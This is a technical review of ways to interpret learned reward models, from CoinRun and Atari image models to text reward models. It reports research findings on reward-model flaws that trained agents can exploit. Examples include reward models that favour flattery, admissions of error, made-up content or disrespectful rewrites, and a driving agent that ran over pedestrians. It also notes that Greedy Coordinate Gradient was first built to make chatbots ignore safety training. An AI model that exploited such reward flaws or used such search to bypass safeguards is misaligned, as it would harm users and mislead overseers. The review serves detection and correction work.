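Correlated objects also make the signs of the changes hard to interpret. Suppose a network's output should rise by 2 when the end of the level comes into view, along with the coin and a long wall. The network could add 1 for each object, or add 3 for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall. Both make the same predictions on ordinary levels, but the search would strengthen the wall in the first network and fade it in the second. Each difference image would be accurate for its own network, and the two networks would make different predictions on a level with the coin but no wall. It would still be wrong to infer that the training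 data had taught the second network that walls are bad.

### Variety in the training data

"Understanding RL Vision", which studied a network trained to play CoinRun, suggests that the game itself made optimised images unreadable. Its diversity hypothesis is that a network tends to develop understandable features at a given level of abstraction if, and only if, its training data vary enough at that level. CoinRun arranges objects differently in each game level, so a network has to recognise them wherever they appear. But the objects are drawn in only a few ways, so the network can recognise them from small, memorised combinations of coloured pixels. This works in the game but gives unpredictable results elsewhere.

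Their own method avoided changing the image. It attributes the network's estimate of success to activity in a hidden layer. Write the estimate as $V(x) = F(A(x))$, where $A(x)$ is the layer's activity and $F$ is the rest of the network. Integrated Gradients assigns to each hidden value

$$A(x) \odot \int_0^1 \nabla F\bigl(\alpha A(x)\bigr)\,d\alpha$$

where $\odot$ means multiplying matching entries. The calculation raises the layer's activity from zero to its actual value and adds up the effect on the estimate along the way. The results sum to $V(x) - F(0)$, so they measure contributions to the estimate as well as sensitivity. The researchers again grouped the layer's channels into a few labelled directions, then marked on the frame where each direction raised or lowered the estimate. The marks distinguished coins, buzzsaws and enemies.

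Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem covers Integrated Gradients, so these labels needed a separate test. The researchers removed the buzzsaw direction from the network's calculations and ran the altered agent on 10,000 levels. Failures caused by buzzsaws rose from 0.37% of levels to 12.76%, while other failures hardly changed. This is much stronger evidence than a convincing picture, but it also showed that the label was incomplete. When the researchers made the buzzsaws invisible, the original agent failed because of them on 32.2% of levels, so the altered network must have had other ways of detecting them.

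To test the hypothesis, the researchers trained networks on different numbers of levels. Two of them independently judged whether the features were understandable. Averaging over two training runs, and over both judges for the last column, gives these figures:

| Training levels | New levels completed | Features judged understandable |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 20% |
| 1,000 | 74% | 14% |
| 10,000 | 97% | 68% |
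| 100,000 | 99% | 84% |

The judges sometimes disagreed widely. For one of the networks trained on 100 levels, one judge gave 52.5% and the other 8.75%. They also weren't fully blind to the number of levels, because they could recognise a network trained on few levels by its smooth estimates of success. The researchers call the hypothesis highly unproven. They also failed to get readable optimised images by randomising the sprites, which is evidence against a simple version of the hypothesis.

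For reward models, variety in the rewarded event may matter more than variety in the surroundings. Filan's networks were trained on many layouts but few ways of reaching the coin. If the hypothesis is right, their features for platforms and enemies should be clearer than those for the general idea of reaching a coin. Training with coins in many positions would then both separate the coin from the wall and make the network's features easier to recognise. Nobody appears to have tested this on a CoinRun reward model.

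### Harmless shaping

Even if the predicted reward does depend on the distance to the end wall, this might not be a fault in the reward model, because different reward functions can lead to the same best behaviour.

Jenner and Gleave (2022), in *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, build on a known family of such functions. Choose any function $\Phi$ that gives each state a number, called its potential. Potential shaping adds the change in potential to the reward for each transition from state $s$ to state $s'$:

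$$r'(s,a,s') = r(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Over an episode of $T$ steps, the added terms cancel in pairs:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\bigl[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\bigr] = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

If the potential is zero at the end of every episode, only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains. The agent can't influence its starting state, so the shaping never changes which behaviour is best.

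If the potential in CoinRun is minus a tenth of the number of steps to the coin, and there is no discounting, each step towards the coin earns an extra 0.1 and each step away loses 0.1. An episode that begins 50 steps from the coin gains an extra 5 in total, whatever route the sprite takes to it.

This holds even if the sprite dies. If an enemy kills it 20 steps from the coin, the potential jumps from −2 to 0 and the fatal transition earns an extra 2. A search on this reward model could therefore produce an image of an enemy touching the sprite. The image would look like proof of a dangerous error, but the best behaviour under the model would still be to reach the coin.

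Jenner and Gleave therefore simplify a reward model before displaying it. They train a second network to choose the potential that makes the rewards as simple as possible while leaving the best behaviour unchanged. They measure simplicity either by how close the rewards are to zero on most transitions or by how little they change from one step to the next. The method needs only the reward model's outputs, so it works for any kind of network.

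Jenner and Gleave started with a reward of 1 at a goal in a 10 by 10 grid and hid it under several kinds of shaping, including random potentials. Their method recovered something close to the original each time. It was less successful on reward models learned from simulated preferences, where the goal tended to become somewhat more visible but the results remained noisy and hard to understand. In mountain car, a standard task of driving a car up a hill, the simplified rewards were clearer but still noisy. Jenner and Gleave conclude that the remaining noise probably reflects real errors in the learned models, because the method produced clean results on shaped versions of the true reward.

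The equivalence also concerns the best possible behaviour, which a real training run may not find. Jenner and Gleave note that shaping can make a task easier or harder to learn, so an agent could behave differently under two rewards that are equivalent in theory.

Shaping can't explain the errors in Filan's networks. He trained them to match rewards of 0 and 10 on individual transitions, so any added shaping would have increased their training error. Shaping is a more plausible explanation for errors in a reward model trained on human judgements, because people often reward progress towards a goal as well as success.

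A researcher can't tell shaping from a real mistake by looking at a single optimised transition. Suppose a reward model adds 1 when the sprite approaches a wall and subtracts 1 when it leaves. The two cancel whenever the sprite returns to where it began. If another model adds 1 for every step spent beside the wall, the total keeps growing, and an agent could do best by standing there. Both models could produce the same picture of a brighter wall, so the researcher has to add up the predicted rewards over a whole round trip to tell them apart.

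## Would saliency maps, occlusion or realistic edits give a better answer?

Hiding objects one at a time is usually a better way to find out which ones affect a recorded frame's score than optimising the pixels. A realistic edit can then test the explanation. Both methods depend on someone choosing the right frame and the right edit, so researchers have also searched for high- and low-scoring inputs among images or behaviour that an environment could plausibly produce. None of these methods reliably predicts how an agent trained on the reward model will behave.

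### Small changes and hidden regions

A saliency map for a reward model overlays the size of each pixel's gradient, $|\partial R/\partial x_i|$, on the original frame, so it marks the pixels that plain gradient ascent would change most in its first step. It takes one gradient calculation and uses only recorded frames, but it describes how the reward responds only to very small pixel changes.

Occlusion measures larger ones. The researcher hides a region of the frame, runs the model again and records how much the predicted reward changes:

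$$\text{importance of region } k = \bigl|R(x) - R(x^{(k)})\bigr|$$

Here $x^{(k)}$ is the frame with region $k$ blurred or painted over. Repeating this for every region gives a heat map.

Saliency maps and occlusion can disagree about the same frame. Suppose a reward model predicts $R = 10\,\sigma(10c - 5)$, where $c$ runs from 0 for an invisible coin to 1 for a fully visible one. With the coin fully visible, the predicted reward is 9.93 and the gradient is only 0.66, because the sigmoid is almost flat there. The gradient suggests that removing the coin would lower the prediction by about 0.66, but hiding it lowers the prediction by 9.87. In CoinRun, frames in which the sprite reaches the coin have the highest scores, so a saliency map for a model like this would be faintest on those frames.

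Occlusion fails when one cue can stand in for another. If a model predicts 10 whenever it detects a coin or an end wall, and an image contains both, hiding either one leaves the prediction at 10, so the heat map is blank at both. The researcher has to hide both at once to see any effect.

The result also depends on what replaces the hidden region. Painting over a coin with sky gives a frame the game could show, but covering it with a grey square adds an object the game doesn't contain. Filan's networks gave large rewards for random noise, so a badly chosen filler could easily have raised their predictions by itself.

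Even so, occlusion would have taken little extra work in Filan's study. He reports removing the coin or the sprite only for a smaller network. Running each main CoinRun network twice more, once without the coin and once without the sprite, would have shown whether its score depended on both objects.

### A reward model that responded to a missing goal

Michaud and colleagues combined saliency maps, occlusion and hand-made inputs. They used the maps to suggest explanations and the hand-made inputs to test those explanations. They also tried several other attribution methods, including Integrated Gradients and Shapley values, but found they performed poorly in their setting.

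Their simplest environment is a small grid, shown to the reward model as greyscale images of 11 by 11 pixels. A goal block appears at random in the top left or bottom right corner. The agent earns a reward of 1 when it moves onto the goal and covers it, and 0 otherwise. The reward model receives the observations before and after each move.

The environment calculates the reward by finding the goal in the first observation and checking whether the agent covers that position in the next. A model that copied this rule would be sensitive to both observations, but the gradient was far larger in the next than in the first. This surprised the researchers, who guessed that the model had learned to predict 0 if a goal block is visible in the next observation and 1 if not. This shortcut works perfectly on the training data, because the only goal disappears from view exactly when the agent covers it.

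They then made three transitions that the environment would never produce:

| Hand-made transition | Correct reward | Predicted reward |
|---|---|---|
| No goal block anywhere | 0 | Close to 1 |
| Two goal blocks, and the agent covers one | 1 | Close to 0 |
| Many goal blocks, and the agent covers one | 1 | Well below 0 |

All three results are consistent with a model that lowers its prediction for each goal block it detects. The saliency map alone could not have established this, because it showed which image mattered but not how it affected the prediction.

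An optimised example might well have hidden the mistake. Raising the predicted reward of an ordinary transition would presumably fade the goal block in the next observation. The goal also vanishes when the agent reaches it, so the picture would look like evidence for the correct rule. The only clue to the mistake would be that the agent hadn't moved to the goal.

The shortcut did less harm than one might expect. In a second environment that Michaud and colleagues built, with goals in both corners, the model predicted about 0 when the agent reached a goal and slightly less than 0 everywhere else. Both numbers were wrong, but reaching a goal still scored higher than anything else the agent could do, so agents trained on the learned reward did almost as well as agents trained on the true one.

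They also describe a hypothetical case where the model would fail badly. If the grid contained an object that removed all the goal blocks when touched, an agent maximising the learned reward would go to that object and get no true reward. This follows directly from the first hand-made transition.

### The ball and the score display

For Atari games, Michaud and colleagues occluded parts of the image by blurring them, because the relevant objects cover several neighbouring pixels and changing one pixel may have no effect. Blurring removes precise information about where an object is and, in a stack of four frames, how it is moving.

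In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks, the predicted reward was most sensitive to the ball. In Seaquest, a submarine game, it was most sensitive to the score display. The difference comes from when each game updates its score. Seaquest updates the display in the same step as the reward, so a model can predict reward by detecting any change in those pixels, without reading the digits. Breakout updates it one step later, too late to help predict that reward.

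Removing the score from the screen disrupted only the Seaquest model's predictions, as expected from the heat maps. The maps were less useful for predicting how well agents would perform. The table gives the agents' true scores after 10 million training steps. All the reward models had learned from frames with the score displayed.

| Game | Score display | Trained on true reward | Trained on reward model | Second as a share of first |
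|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | Shown | 360.3 | 141.9 | 39% |
| Breakout | Removed | 258.5 | 90.1 | 35% |
| Seaquest | Shown | 1,746 | 712 | 41% |
| Seaquest | Removed | 934 | 540 | 58% |

Removing the display lowered the Seaquest agent's score from 712 to 540, but the Breakout agent lost a larger share of its score, even though its reward model had never used the display. The heat maps would suggest the opposite. Removing the display also lowered the scores of agents trained on the true reward, so some of the loss was unrelated to the reward models. The figures include no measure of spread, and the difference between the two games could be chance.

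Michaud and colleagues conclude that existing methods often pick up changes in reward that don't affect behaviour. Multiplying every reward by a large positive number changes all the outputs greatly without changing the best behaviour. Swapping the rewards of the best and second-best states may change the outputs only slightly, but can change the best behaviour completely. A heat map would emphasise the first difference and could miss the second. The researchers call their methods conservative because these methods find major differences along with many irrelevant ones. They also warn that the methods aren't guaranteed to find every fault and could create a false sense of security.

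They suggest building on EPIC, a measure of how far apart two reward functions are. EPIC can't replace a heat map, because using it to check a reward model requires the true reward, which researchers usually don't have.

### The highest- and lowest-scoring recorded frames

Occlusion is only useful if the chosen observation is informative. In *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019) chose the observations with the highest and lowest predicted reward from recorded play. They then moved a 3-by-3-pixel mask, filled with the game's background colour, across each of the four stacked frames in an observation and recorded the absolute change in the predicted reward.

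For each game, the researchers ranked 12 recordings made by partly trained agents, then trained a reward model to give stretches of better recordings a higher total reward than stretches of worse ones. They covered the score and the number of lives on the screen so that the model couldn't use them.

In Breakout, the highest-scoring observation had many bricks missing and the ball heading towards another. The prediction depended mainly on the remaining bricks and somewhat on the ball and paddle. In the lowest-scoring observation, every brick was in place, and the heat map was strongest on the bottom rows, which the ball reaches first.

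This differs from the other Breakout result, in which the ball mattered most, because the two models learned different things. Michaud and colleagues trained theirs to predict the reward for a single step, and a brick breaks only when the ball hits it. Brown and colleagues trained theirs by comparing each stretch from a worse recording with a stretch from the same point or later in a better one, which encouraged predictions that rise as the game progresses. The number of missing bricks is a good measure of that progress. An agent trained on this reward scored 221 on average, while the best recording had scored 32.

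The heat maps display absolute changes, so they don't show whether a region raises or lowers the prediction. In Breakout, painting a brick in the background colour is close to what the game does when the ball destroys it, so seeing the prediction rise would have directly supported the explanation that the model rewards missing bricks.

Some other games were much harder to interpret. In Hero, where the player explores a maze, the researchers couldn't make sense of the highest-scoring observation, although the heat map marked the character and the surrounding walls. In Q\*bert, where the player hops around a pyramid of stairs and changes their colour, the map marked various stairs without any clear meaning. The agent trained on the Hero reward scored 0. The one trained on the Q\*bert reward averaged 32,346, against 800 for the best recording, by repeatedly luring an enemy off the edge of the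 pyramid, a trick that none of the recordings showed. So a reward model whose heat map is hard to interpret can train an agent that scores nothing or one that far outscores the best recording.

The maps can still reveal a cue that the researchers forgot to cover. For the racing game Enduro, Brown and colleagues covered the lower half of the dashboard to hide the car's position in the race, but the odometer remained visible, and both of the game's heat maps marked it. Distance travelled increases with progress in the race, so a model could use the odometer instead of learning what good driving looks like. The researchers conclude more generally that their networks were learning relevant features. The heat maps for most games fit that conclusion, but they show only two observations per game, the highest-scoring and the lowest-scoring.

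Searching recorded frames guarantees realistic pictures, but on ordinary CoinRun levels it still couldn't separate the coin from the end wall.

### Searching through an image generator

A generator can produce scenes that nobody recorded while avoiding the random-looking pixels of an unrestricted search. It is a network that turns a short list of numbers, called a code, into an image. Instead of changing thousands of pixels separately, the search changes the code:

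$$\max_z\; R\bigl(g(z)\bigr) - \alpha\,\rho(z)$$

Here $g(z)$ is the image produced from the code $z$, and $\rho(z)$ penalises codes unlike those of real frames. The gradient passes from the score through the image to the code. The search can move an object or add another if the generator has learned to do so, but the generator cannot easily produce fine noise.

Rupprecht, Ibrahim and Pal (2019), in *Finding and Visualizing Weaknesses of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, used this approach on agents instead of reward models. They searched for images that raised or lowered an agent's estimate of future reward, or its preference for a particular action. They had first tried optimising pixels directly, with blurring, jitter, rotation, scaling and a smoothness penalty, but the results looked nothing like the game, as in Filan's searches.

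Rupprecht and colleagues used a generator with a code of 100 numbers and trained it on 10,000 frames of each agent's play. An ordinary generator tends to leave out small objects because a few wrong pixels hardly affect its average error. In Pong, it can leave out the ball. They therefore gave more weight to pixels with high saliency for the agent, and trained the generator to produce images that made the agent respond as it did to the originals.

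To test this, they had agents play while receiving only a generator's copies of the frames. The Pong agent, which normally scored 14, scored −8 with an ordinary generator and 14 with theirs. But in Q\*bert the score fell from 64 to 31, so the copies must have lost something the agent needed.

The searches exposed real faults. In Seaquest, the submarine has to surface before its oxygen runs out. When Rupprecht and colleagues searched for scenes in which the agent gave a high value to moving up, many showed very low oxygen, as expected. But searches for every other action also produced scenes with low oxygen, which suggested that the agent hadn't learned to surface. They then watched it play and found that suffocation was its main cause of death.

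In a driving simulator, the researchers trained an agent where pedestrians crossed the road carefully, then searched for scenes in which it expected low future reward. The 16 samples they show contain traffic lights, other cars and junctions, but no pedestrian about to be hit. They suspected that the agent had not learned to avoid people, so they tested it among pedestrians who stepped out while looking at their phones, and it ran them over.

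The second test was essential because the pedestrians could have been missing for another reason. The generator had learned from the agent's own experience, in which people rarely stepped in front of the car, so it may have been unable to draw such a scene, no matter how badly the agent would have rated it.

The generator can create some new combinations. On average, about a quarter of the pixels in a generated driving scene differed noticeably from those in the closest training frame. But this difference doesn't show that the generator can separate objects that always appear together.

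To use this method on a CoinRun reward model, a researcher could encode a real transition, search from its code, and compare the result with the generator's copy of the transition. Comparing it with the original transition would mix the effects of the search with errors in the copy. One drawback of realism is that the search would probably never find Filan's high predictions for random noise.

### Optimising actions in a learned simulator

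A realistic frame may still be one that no agent could reach. Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments Using Human Feedback*, dealt with this by optimising the agent's actions, extending the method that *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* had tested on two-dimensional tasks. They first trained a simulator, a network that predicts the next images from earlier images and a sequence of actions. They then searched for the actions that gave the highest or lowest total predicted reward:

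$$\max_{a_1,\dots,a_T}\;\text{or}\;\min_{a_1,\dots,a_T}\;\sum_{t=1}^{T} R(\hat o_t), \qquad \hat o_t = D(o_0, a_1, \dots, a_t)$$

Here $D$ is the simulator, $o_0$ is a real starting image and $\hat o_t$ is the image predicted after $t$ actions. The gradient passes through the reward model and then through the simulator to the actions. If the simulator is accurate, the search can find actions that move the agent closer to an apple, but it can't brighten the apple's pixels.

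The task was to collect apples in a 3D arena while avoiding either its edge or certain red blocks. Contractors watched short simulated clips and drew a curve for each, scoring every moment between −1 and 1. The scores depended mainly on the distance to the nearest visible apple, with negative scores for danger.

The first reward model learned from 500 curves for clips made with random actions. The researchers then used this model to make 200 more clips, half of them optimised for high predicted reward and half for low. A contractor rated these too, and the researchers trained an improved model on the ratings.

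This is a better use of optimised examples than Filan's adversarial training, which labelled them all 0 without anyone checking the frames. This approach also required far more work. The simulator needed about 160 hours of human play, and the two sets of ratings took 8 hours and 2 hours.

In the version with an edge, the final agent collected two of the three apples on average. Training it caused 3 to 20 times fewer falls than ordinary reinforcement learning, and those falls were mistakes by the people who supplied the recorded play. But Rahtz and colleagues don't compare this agent with one trained without the 200 optimised clips. Performance levelled off at about 250 ratings from the combined set, so the optimised clips may have added little.

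The learned simulator also made mistakes: apples sometimes shimmered in and out of view, and long sequences could degrade into a jumble of colours. The reward model's predictions then fluctuated with the images. An optimised sequence could therefore exploit faults in the simulator as well as in the reward model, although a person watching the clip would probably notice. The contractors were told to give a score of 0 when the picture became too blurred to follow.

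The kind of reward may affect how well the search works. With scores based on distance, a small change in the actions usually changes the total. The researchers suspected that the search would be harder if the reward came only when the agent ate an apple, because the actions would need large, very specific changes to change the score. They could not test this because their models trained on such rewards were too poor. CoinRun's reward has the same problem, so the method might fail there unless the search began with the sprite very close to the coin.

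Rahtz and colleagues got their clearest information about individual reward models by steering through the simulator with a keyboard while a graph displayed the predicted reward. They could start from a scene where the agent had failed, walk towards an apple and see whether the prediction rose. The models' test loss was only weakly related to how well the agents performed. Steering by hand is too slow for comparing many models, but each step makes a realistic edit to the scene.

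### Comparing alternative behaviour

*Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* also uses only behaviour that is possible in the environment, but each explanation pairs part of the agent's behaviour with an alternative that starts from the same state. For example, if a car gets an average reward of 4 for driving straight and 2 for swerving, a reader can guess that the model penalises swerving.

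The study used a small grid representing a burning building, where the agent earned a reward of 10 for each person it rescued and 1 for each step it spent using a fire extinguisher. The reward model learned from 1,000 demonstrations. An algorithm then searched for alternative stretches of play that scored well on six criteria, including a large difference in predicted reward, similarity to the original, and shortness. The stretches it found averaged fewer than three steps.

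To measure how informative the explanations were, the researchers trained a second network on 800 of them. It learned to predict the average reward from 46 hand-made descriptions of each stretch, such as the average distance to the nearest person. The researchers then calculated the Pearson correlation between the second network's predictions and the reward model's outputs on explanations the second network had not seen. The correlation reached at most 0.60, so a straight-line fit would account for about 36% of the variation in reward. Randomly chosen alternatives gave much lower correlations.

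Rescaling the rewards or adding a constant to them doesn't change the Pearson correlation. This partly answers Michaud and colleagues' objection that interpretability methods respond to irrelevant differences, but the correlation doesn't account for reward shaping.

A correlation of 0.60 is moderate, and it doesn't measure how much a person would learn. People are unlikely to study 800 pairs or reduce each one to 46 numbers, but they might need far fewer examples to notice a pattern. The study tested only one reward model in one environment, and it included no human readers. The method also needs an environment that can return to an earlier state, which is easy in a grid but often impossible with a physical robot.

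### Choosing a method

The methods answer different questions, and the most convincing studies used one to find a possible fault and another to confirm it.

| Question | Suitable method | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Which pixels would change this frame's score if they changed slightly? | Saliency map | Says little about removing an object |
| Which objects does this frame's score depend on? | Occlusion | Misses cues that can replace each other, and depends on the filler |
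| Does the model rely on the coin or the wall? | A hand-made edit that separates them | Someone has to suspect the wall first |
| What do the best- and worst-rated recorded frames contain? | A search of recorded play with heat maps, as in Brown and colleagues | Can't separate objects that always appear together |
| Which plausible but unrecorded scenes get extreme scores? | A search through a generator's code, as in Rupprecht and colleagues | The generator may be unable to draw the important scene |
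| What behaviour does the model rate highest or lowest? | Optimised actions in a learned simulator, as in Rahtz and colleagues | Errors in the simulator |
| How would another choice from the same state have scored? | Counterfactual trajectories | No tests with human readers |
| Can any image at all get an absurdly high score? | Unrestricted optimisation of pixels | The image may never occur |
| Will an agent trained on this reward behave well? | Training an agent and testing it in changed environments | Slow, and a failure may come from the agent's training |

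## Can the same approach be used on reward models for text and generated images?

Pixel ascent doesn't transfer directly to text, because text is made of tokens (words, parts of words or symbols from a fixed vocabulary), which can't be adjusted by small amounts as pixels can. Researchers instead find out what raises a text reward model's score by searching over whole tokens, changing one aspect of a real answer, or changing the activity inside the network. Reward models for generated images do take pixels as input, but most of the evidence about them comes from training image generators to raise the scores these models give.

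### Steps that land between words

The network first turns each token into an embedding, a list of usually thousands of numbers. Gradient ascent can change these numbers just as it changes pixels. But after a small step, the embedding no longer matches any token, so the result can't be read as text.

The gradient can still suggest replacements. If a token has embedding $e$ and another has embedding $e'$, the same approximation as for pixels estimates the effect of swapping them:

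$$R(e') - R(e) \approx \nabla R(e)\cdot(e' - e)$$

This estimate can be badly wrong, because the embeddings of different tokens may be far apart. Suppose each embedding is a single number, with "good" at 1, "fine" at 2 and "great" at 4, and the predicted reward is $4e - e^2$. The slope at "good" is 2, so the estimated rise is 2 for "fine" and 6 for "great". The reward actually rises by 1 for "fine" and falls by 3 for "great". A search over tokens therefore has to run the reward model on each promising swap.

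Wu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution*, used the same formula to divide the reward for a step of reasoning among its tokens. For each token, they estimated how much the reward would fall if a padding token, which carries almost no meaning, replaced it. A mathematics model scored 40.3% on the AIME 2024 competition problems when they added these token rewards to the usual training, compared with 28.8% without them. They used only the size of each estimate, because using its sign as well gave worse results. They suspect the cause was an imbalance between positive and negative terms, so the signs may have been correct.

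### Every possible one-token answer

Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, used exhaustive search instead of gradients. They had ten open reward models score every token in their vocabularies as a complete answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" There were about 128,000 answers for models built on Llama 3 and 256,000 for those built on Gemma. The models had between 2 and 27 billion parameters and ranked high on RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model gives the better of two answers a higher score. An exhaustive search can't stop at a local peak, so it finds each model's highest-scoring one-token answer.

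Two models from the same developer gave very different rankings. The one built on Gemma 2 scored words such as "LOVE", "felicity" and "wonder" highest, and slurs and words for violence lowest. The one built on Llama 3.2 scored "freedom" highest, and its lowest-scoring items were mostly fragments of computer code. They also included "homosexuals", which it scored below "jihadists".

Christian and colleagues suggest that words for minority groups appear disproportionately in the unsafe or rejected answers used for training, but they could not confirm this because developers document their training data poorly. If so, the words accompanied bad answers without making them bad, much as the wall accompanied the coin in CoinRun.

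A low score might also mean only that a word is a poor answer to this question. Christian and colleagues therefore asked for both the "best" and the "worst" thing ever. Many tokens scored low on both questions. A few scored high on both, including "depends" and "sonder", a recently coined word for realising that every stranger has a life as complex as one's own. Common words tended to score higher than rare ones. After the researchers accounted for how positive or negative each word was, this effect remained significant in eight of the ten models for "worst" but only two for "best".

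They also compared the models with people, using 1.8 million choices from EloEverything, a website where visitors decide which of two things they rank higher. The models' rankings had an average correlation of 0.29 with the human ranking and 0.55 with each other, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. People ranked "Universe" first, while its average rank among the models was 320th. "Black people" ranked about 203rd for people and 6,591st for the models, out of roughly 7,500 items. The visitors are not a representative sample, and they saw pictures and answered a slightly different question, so the modest overall correlation is weak evidence of error. These differences less easily explain the gap of more than 6,000 places for "Black people".

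The underlying pre-trained language model also affected the rankings, even after the researchers accounted for RewardBench position. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026), a follow-up from the same group, combines the exhaustive search with controlled training runs and traces some of these biases to pre-training.

### Searching for longer answers

There are far too many longer answers to try them all, so Christian and colleagues adapted Greedy Coordinate Gradient, a method first developed to find text that makes a chatbot ignore its safety training. It uses the gradient to propose token swaps, then repeats the process from the improved text. The number of tokens stays the same.

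They ran it on the Gemma 2 model that gave "LOVE" a high score. "LOVE" scored 4.56 on its own and 9.05 with the asterisks that mark bold text on either side. The formatting, or perhaps just the extra tokens, roughly doubled the score.

One search resembles the optimisation of a real observation because it began with an ordinary answer to "What is the best thing ever?", which said that no objectively best thing exists and that everyone has their own preferences. The optimised version scored 9.34. It still said that there was no universal best thing, but it was no longer grammatical and now included the word "congratulations" and the phrase "bespoke bliss". A search that began with a row of x's reached 9.68.

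When Christian and colleagues asked for the worst thing ever and started the search from x's, it produced words about endless debate and the impossibility of measurement. This suggests that the surviving theme was not simply left over from the starting answer. They conclude that answers stressing subjectivity score highly on both questions. The agreement between different starts makes this more convincing than either result alone, although both come from one model.

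### Rewriting a real answer

Ungrammatical answers may be out of distribution, like CoinRun frames full of noise. *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations* (Jiang, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) kept the text readable by having the language model GPT-4o rewrite real answers.

Jiang and colleagues began with two answers to the same prompt, scored by the reward model. For each of 15 attributes, including correctness, harmlessness, clarity and length, GPT-4o picked out the relevant words, then rewrote the higher-scoring answer to be worse in that respect or the lower-scoring answer to be better. They called a rewrite a counterfactual if it reversed the order of the two scores and a semifactual if it did not. An attribute's preference flip rate is the share of pairs in which rewriting an answer for that attribute reverses the order.

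The method found reversals in both directions for 69% of pairs in a dataset about harmlessness and 80% in one about helpfulness, but only 33% in a third dataset with much longer answers. The two simpler rewriting methods used for comparison found them for at most 26% of pairs in any dataset.

Of three small reward models, only one had trained on the harmlessness data, and, as one would expect, its ranking of two answers was the most likely to reverse when the good answer was made more harmful. But that model also scored some rewrites strangely. For a prompt about betting on dog fights, it correctly scored a refusal above the bad answer, but making the refusal disrespectful or adding false information to it raised the refusal's score further. Adding details about how to pick a winning dog raised the bad answer's score, in one case above the refusal's. Two larger models, with 8 billion parameters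 each, also scored some disrespectful rewrites higher.

In another example, two models both gave a higher score to an answer that withheld private information about a phone number than to one that tried to identify the number's owner. The model without harmlessness training reversed this order when the preferred answer was made less appropriate, less assertive or less relevant. The model with harmlessness training kept the order after those changes, but reversed it when the preferred answer's handling of sensitive information was changed. Testing the models only on the original pair would not have revealed this difference.

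Flip rates depend on the initial gap between the two scores. Lowering the better answer's score by 4 points does not reverse the preference if that answer led by 5, but lowering it by 2 points does if it led by 1. The change in score is more informative, and Jiang and colleagues use it to choose their examples. A rewrite can also change more than the intended attribute. Making an answer less clear may make it longer, and either change could explain the new score.

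A cheaper approach is to label existing answers and look for patterns. Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2024), in *SEAL*, labelled the answers in 160,800 pairs for 19 features and fitted

$$r_i = \alpha_i + \sum_\tau \beta_\tau\, t_i(\tau)$$

where $t_i(\tau)$ is 1 if answer $i$ has feature $\tau$ and 0 otherwise, and $\alpha_i$ accounts for the prompt. Training on this dataset moved the coefficient for harmlessness from −0.85 to 2.09, so a harmless answer then scored about 2 points more than a harmful one with the same other labels. The fit can't account for a feature that nobody labelled. Revel and colleagues therefore also rewrote answers, and found that a more positive tone often made the model's scores disagree more with people's choices.

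### Finding biases that nobody listed

All these edits require someone to choose what to change. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026), for example, corrects for five known biases, such as length and bold text, and acknowledges that the method may not work for others.

*Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy, 2026) used a language model to propose possible biases in plain words and refine them over several rounds. The search recovered known biases and found new ones. Skywork-V2-8B, a leading open reward model, often wrongly favoured answers with made-up content or redundant spacing, an attribute few people would have thought to test.

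*RewardExplainer* (2026) looked for biases in 50 pairs of answers scored by another model, RM-Mistral-7B. It found that the model's scores could rise with unnecessary elaboration, prestigious-sounding language and numerical statements of uncertainty. To correct such biases, the researchers had GPT-4o add one of these features to only the worse answer in a pair, without changing its meaning. They then trained the reward model to still prefer the better answer. Grander wording shouldn't make an answer better, so this preference is probably right unless the rewrite improves the worse answer by accident.

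*Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2026) takes the approach closest to optimising an example. It uses the reward model to guide a search for answers that the model scores wrongly, without a list of attributes, and then trains the model on those failures.

### Features inside a preference model

Hidden activity is continuous, so researchers can change it by any amount, although the result may not correspond to any possible text. They first need to know what the activity represents. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites hidden activity $h$ as a sum of a few features from a large collection:

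$$h \approx b + \sum_i f_i\, d_i$$

Each $d_i$ is a fixed direction, and $f_i$ measures how strongly feature $i$ is active and is usually zero. Ideally, each feature has a recognisable meaning.

*Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders* (Riggs, 2024) applied this to a reward model with about 7 billion parameters. Riggs used autoencoders with 32,000 features each for six of the model's layers, and examined the 2,000 pairs of answers with the largest differences in score. Riggs used a gradient-based estimate to pick out the 300 most influential features in a layer, then removed them one at a time and measured the actual change in reward.

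Features for "I don't know", repeated text and web addresses lowered the score. Features for polite replies to thanks and for admitting a mistake raised it. Riggs used these features to write test conversations. Adding "Thank you. No problem!" to a correct answer about the capital of France raised its score, and so did telling the user "You're right" and admitting an error. An answer with a made-up web address scored lower than an irrelevant fact about Paris.

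Removing the features usually closed only part of the gap between two answers' scores, so other parts of the network must have contributed. Features for film titles and famous names also affected the score, but Riggs couldn't use them to write answers that exploited the model.

One commenter asked whether reading high-scoring answers and testing a few guesses would have found the same biases without an autoencoder. Riggs replied that the autoencoder's features help to isolate an effect, because someone who shortens an answer to test for length might also remove its full stop, which itself affects the score. Riggs did not compare the two methods.

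The other objection was that the custom examples may show only that the model fails on unfamiliar text, while its predictions for ordinary answers depend on something more sensible. The commenter counted phrases in the training data. Among pairs where only one answer contained a web address, that answer was rejected in 940 cases and preferred in 199. For "I don't know", the counts were 230 and 165. Always choosing the answer without the phrase would therefore be right for about 83% of the web address pairs, but only 58% of the "I don't know" pairs.

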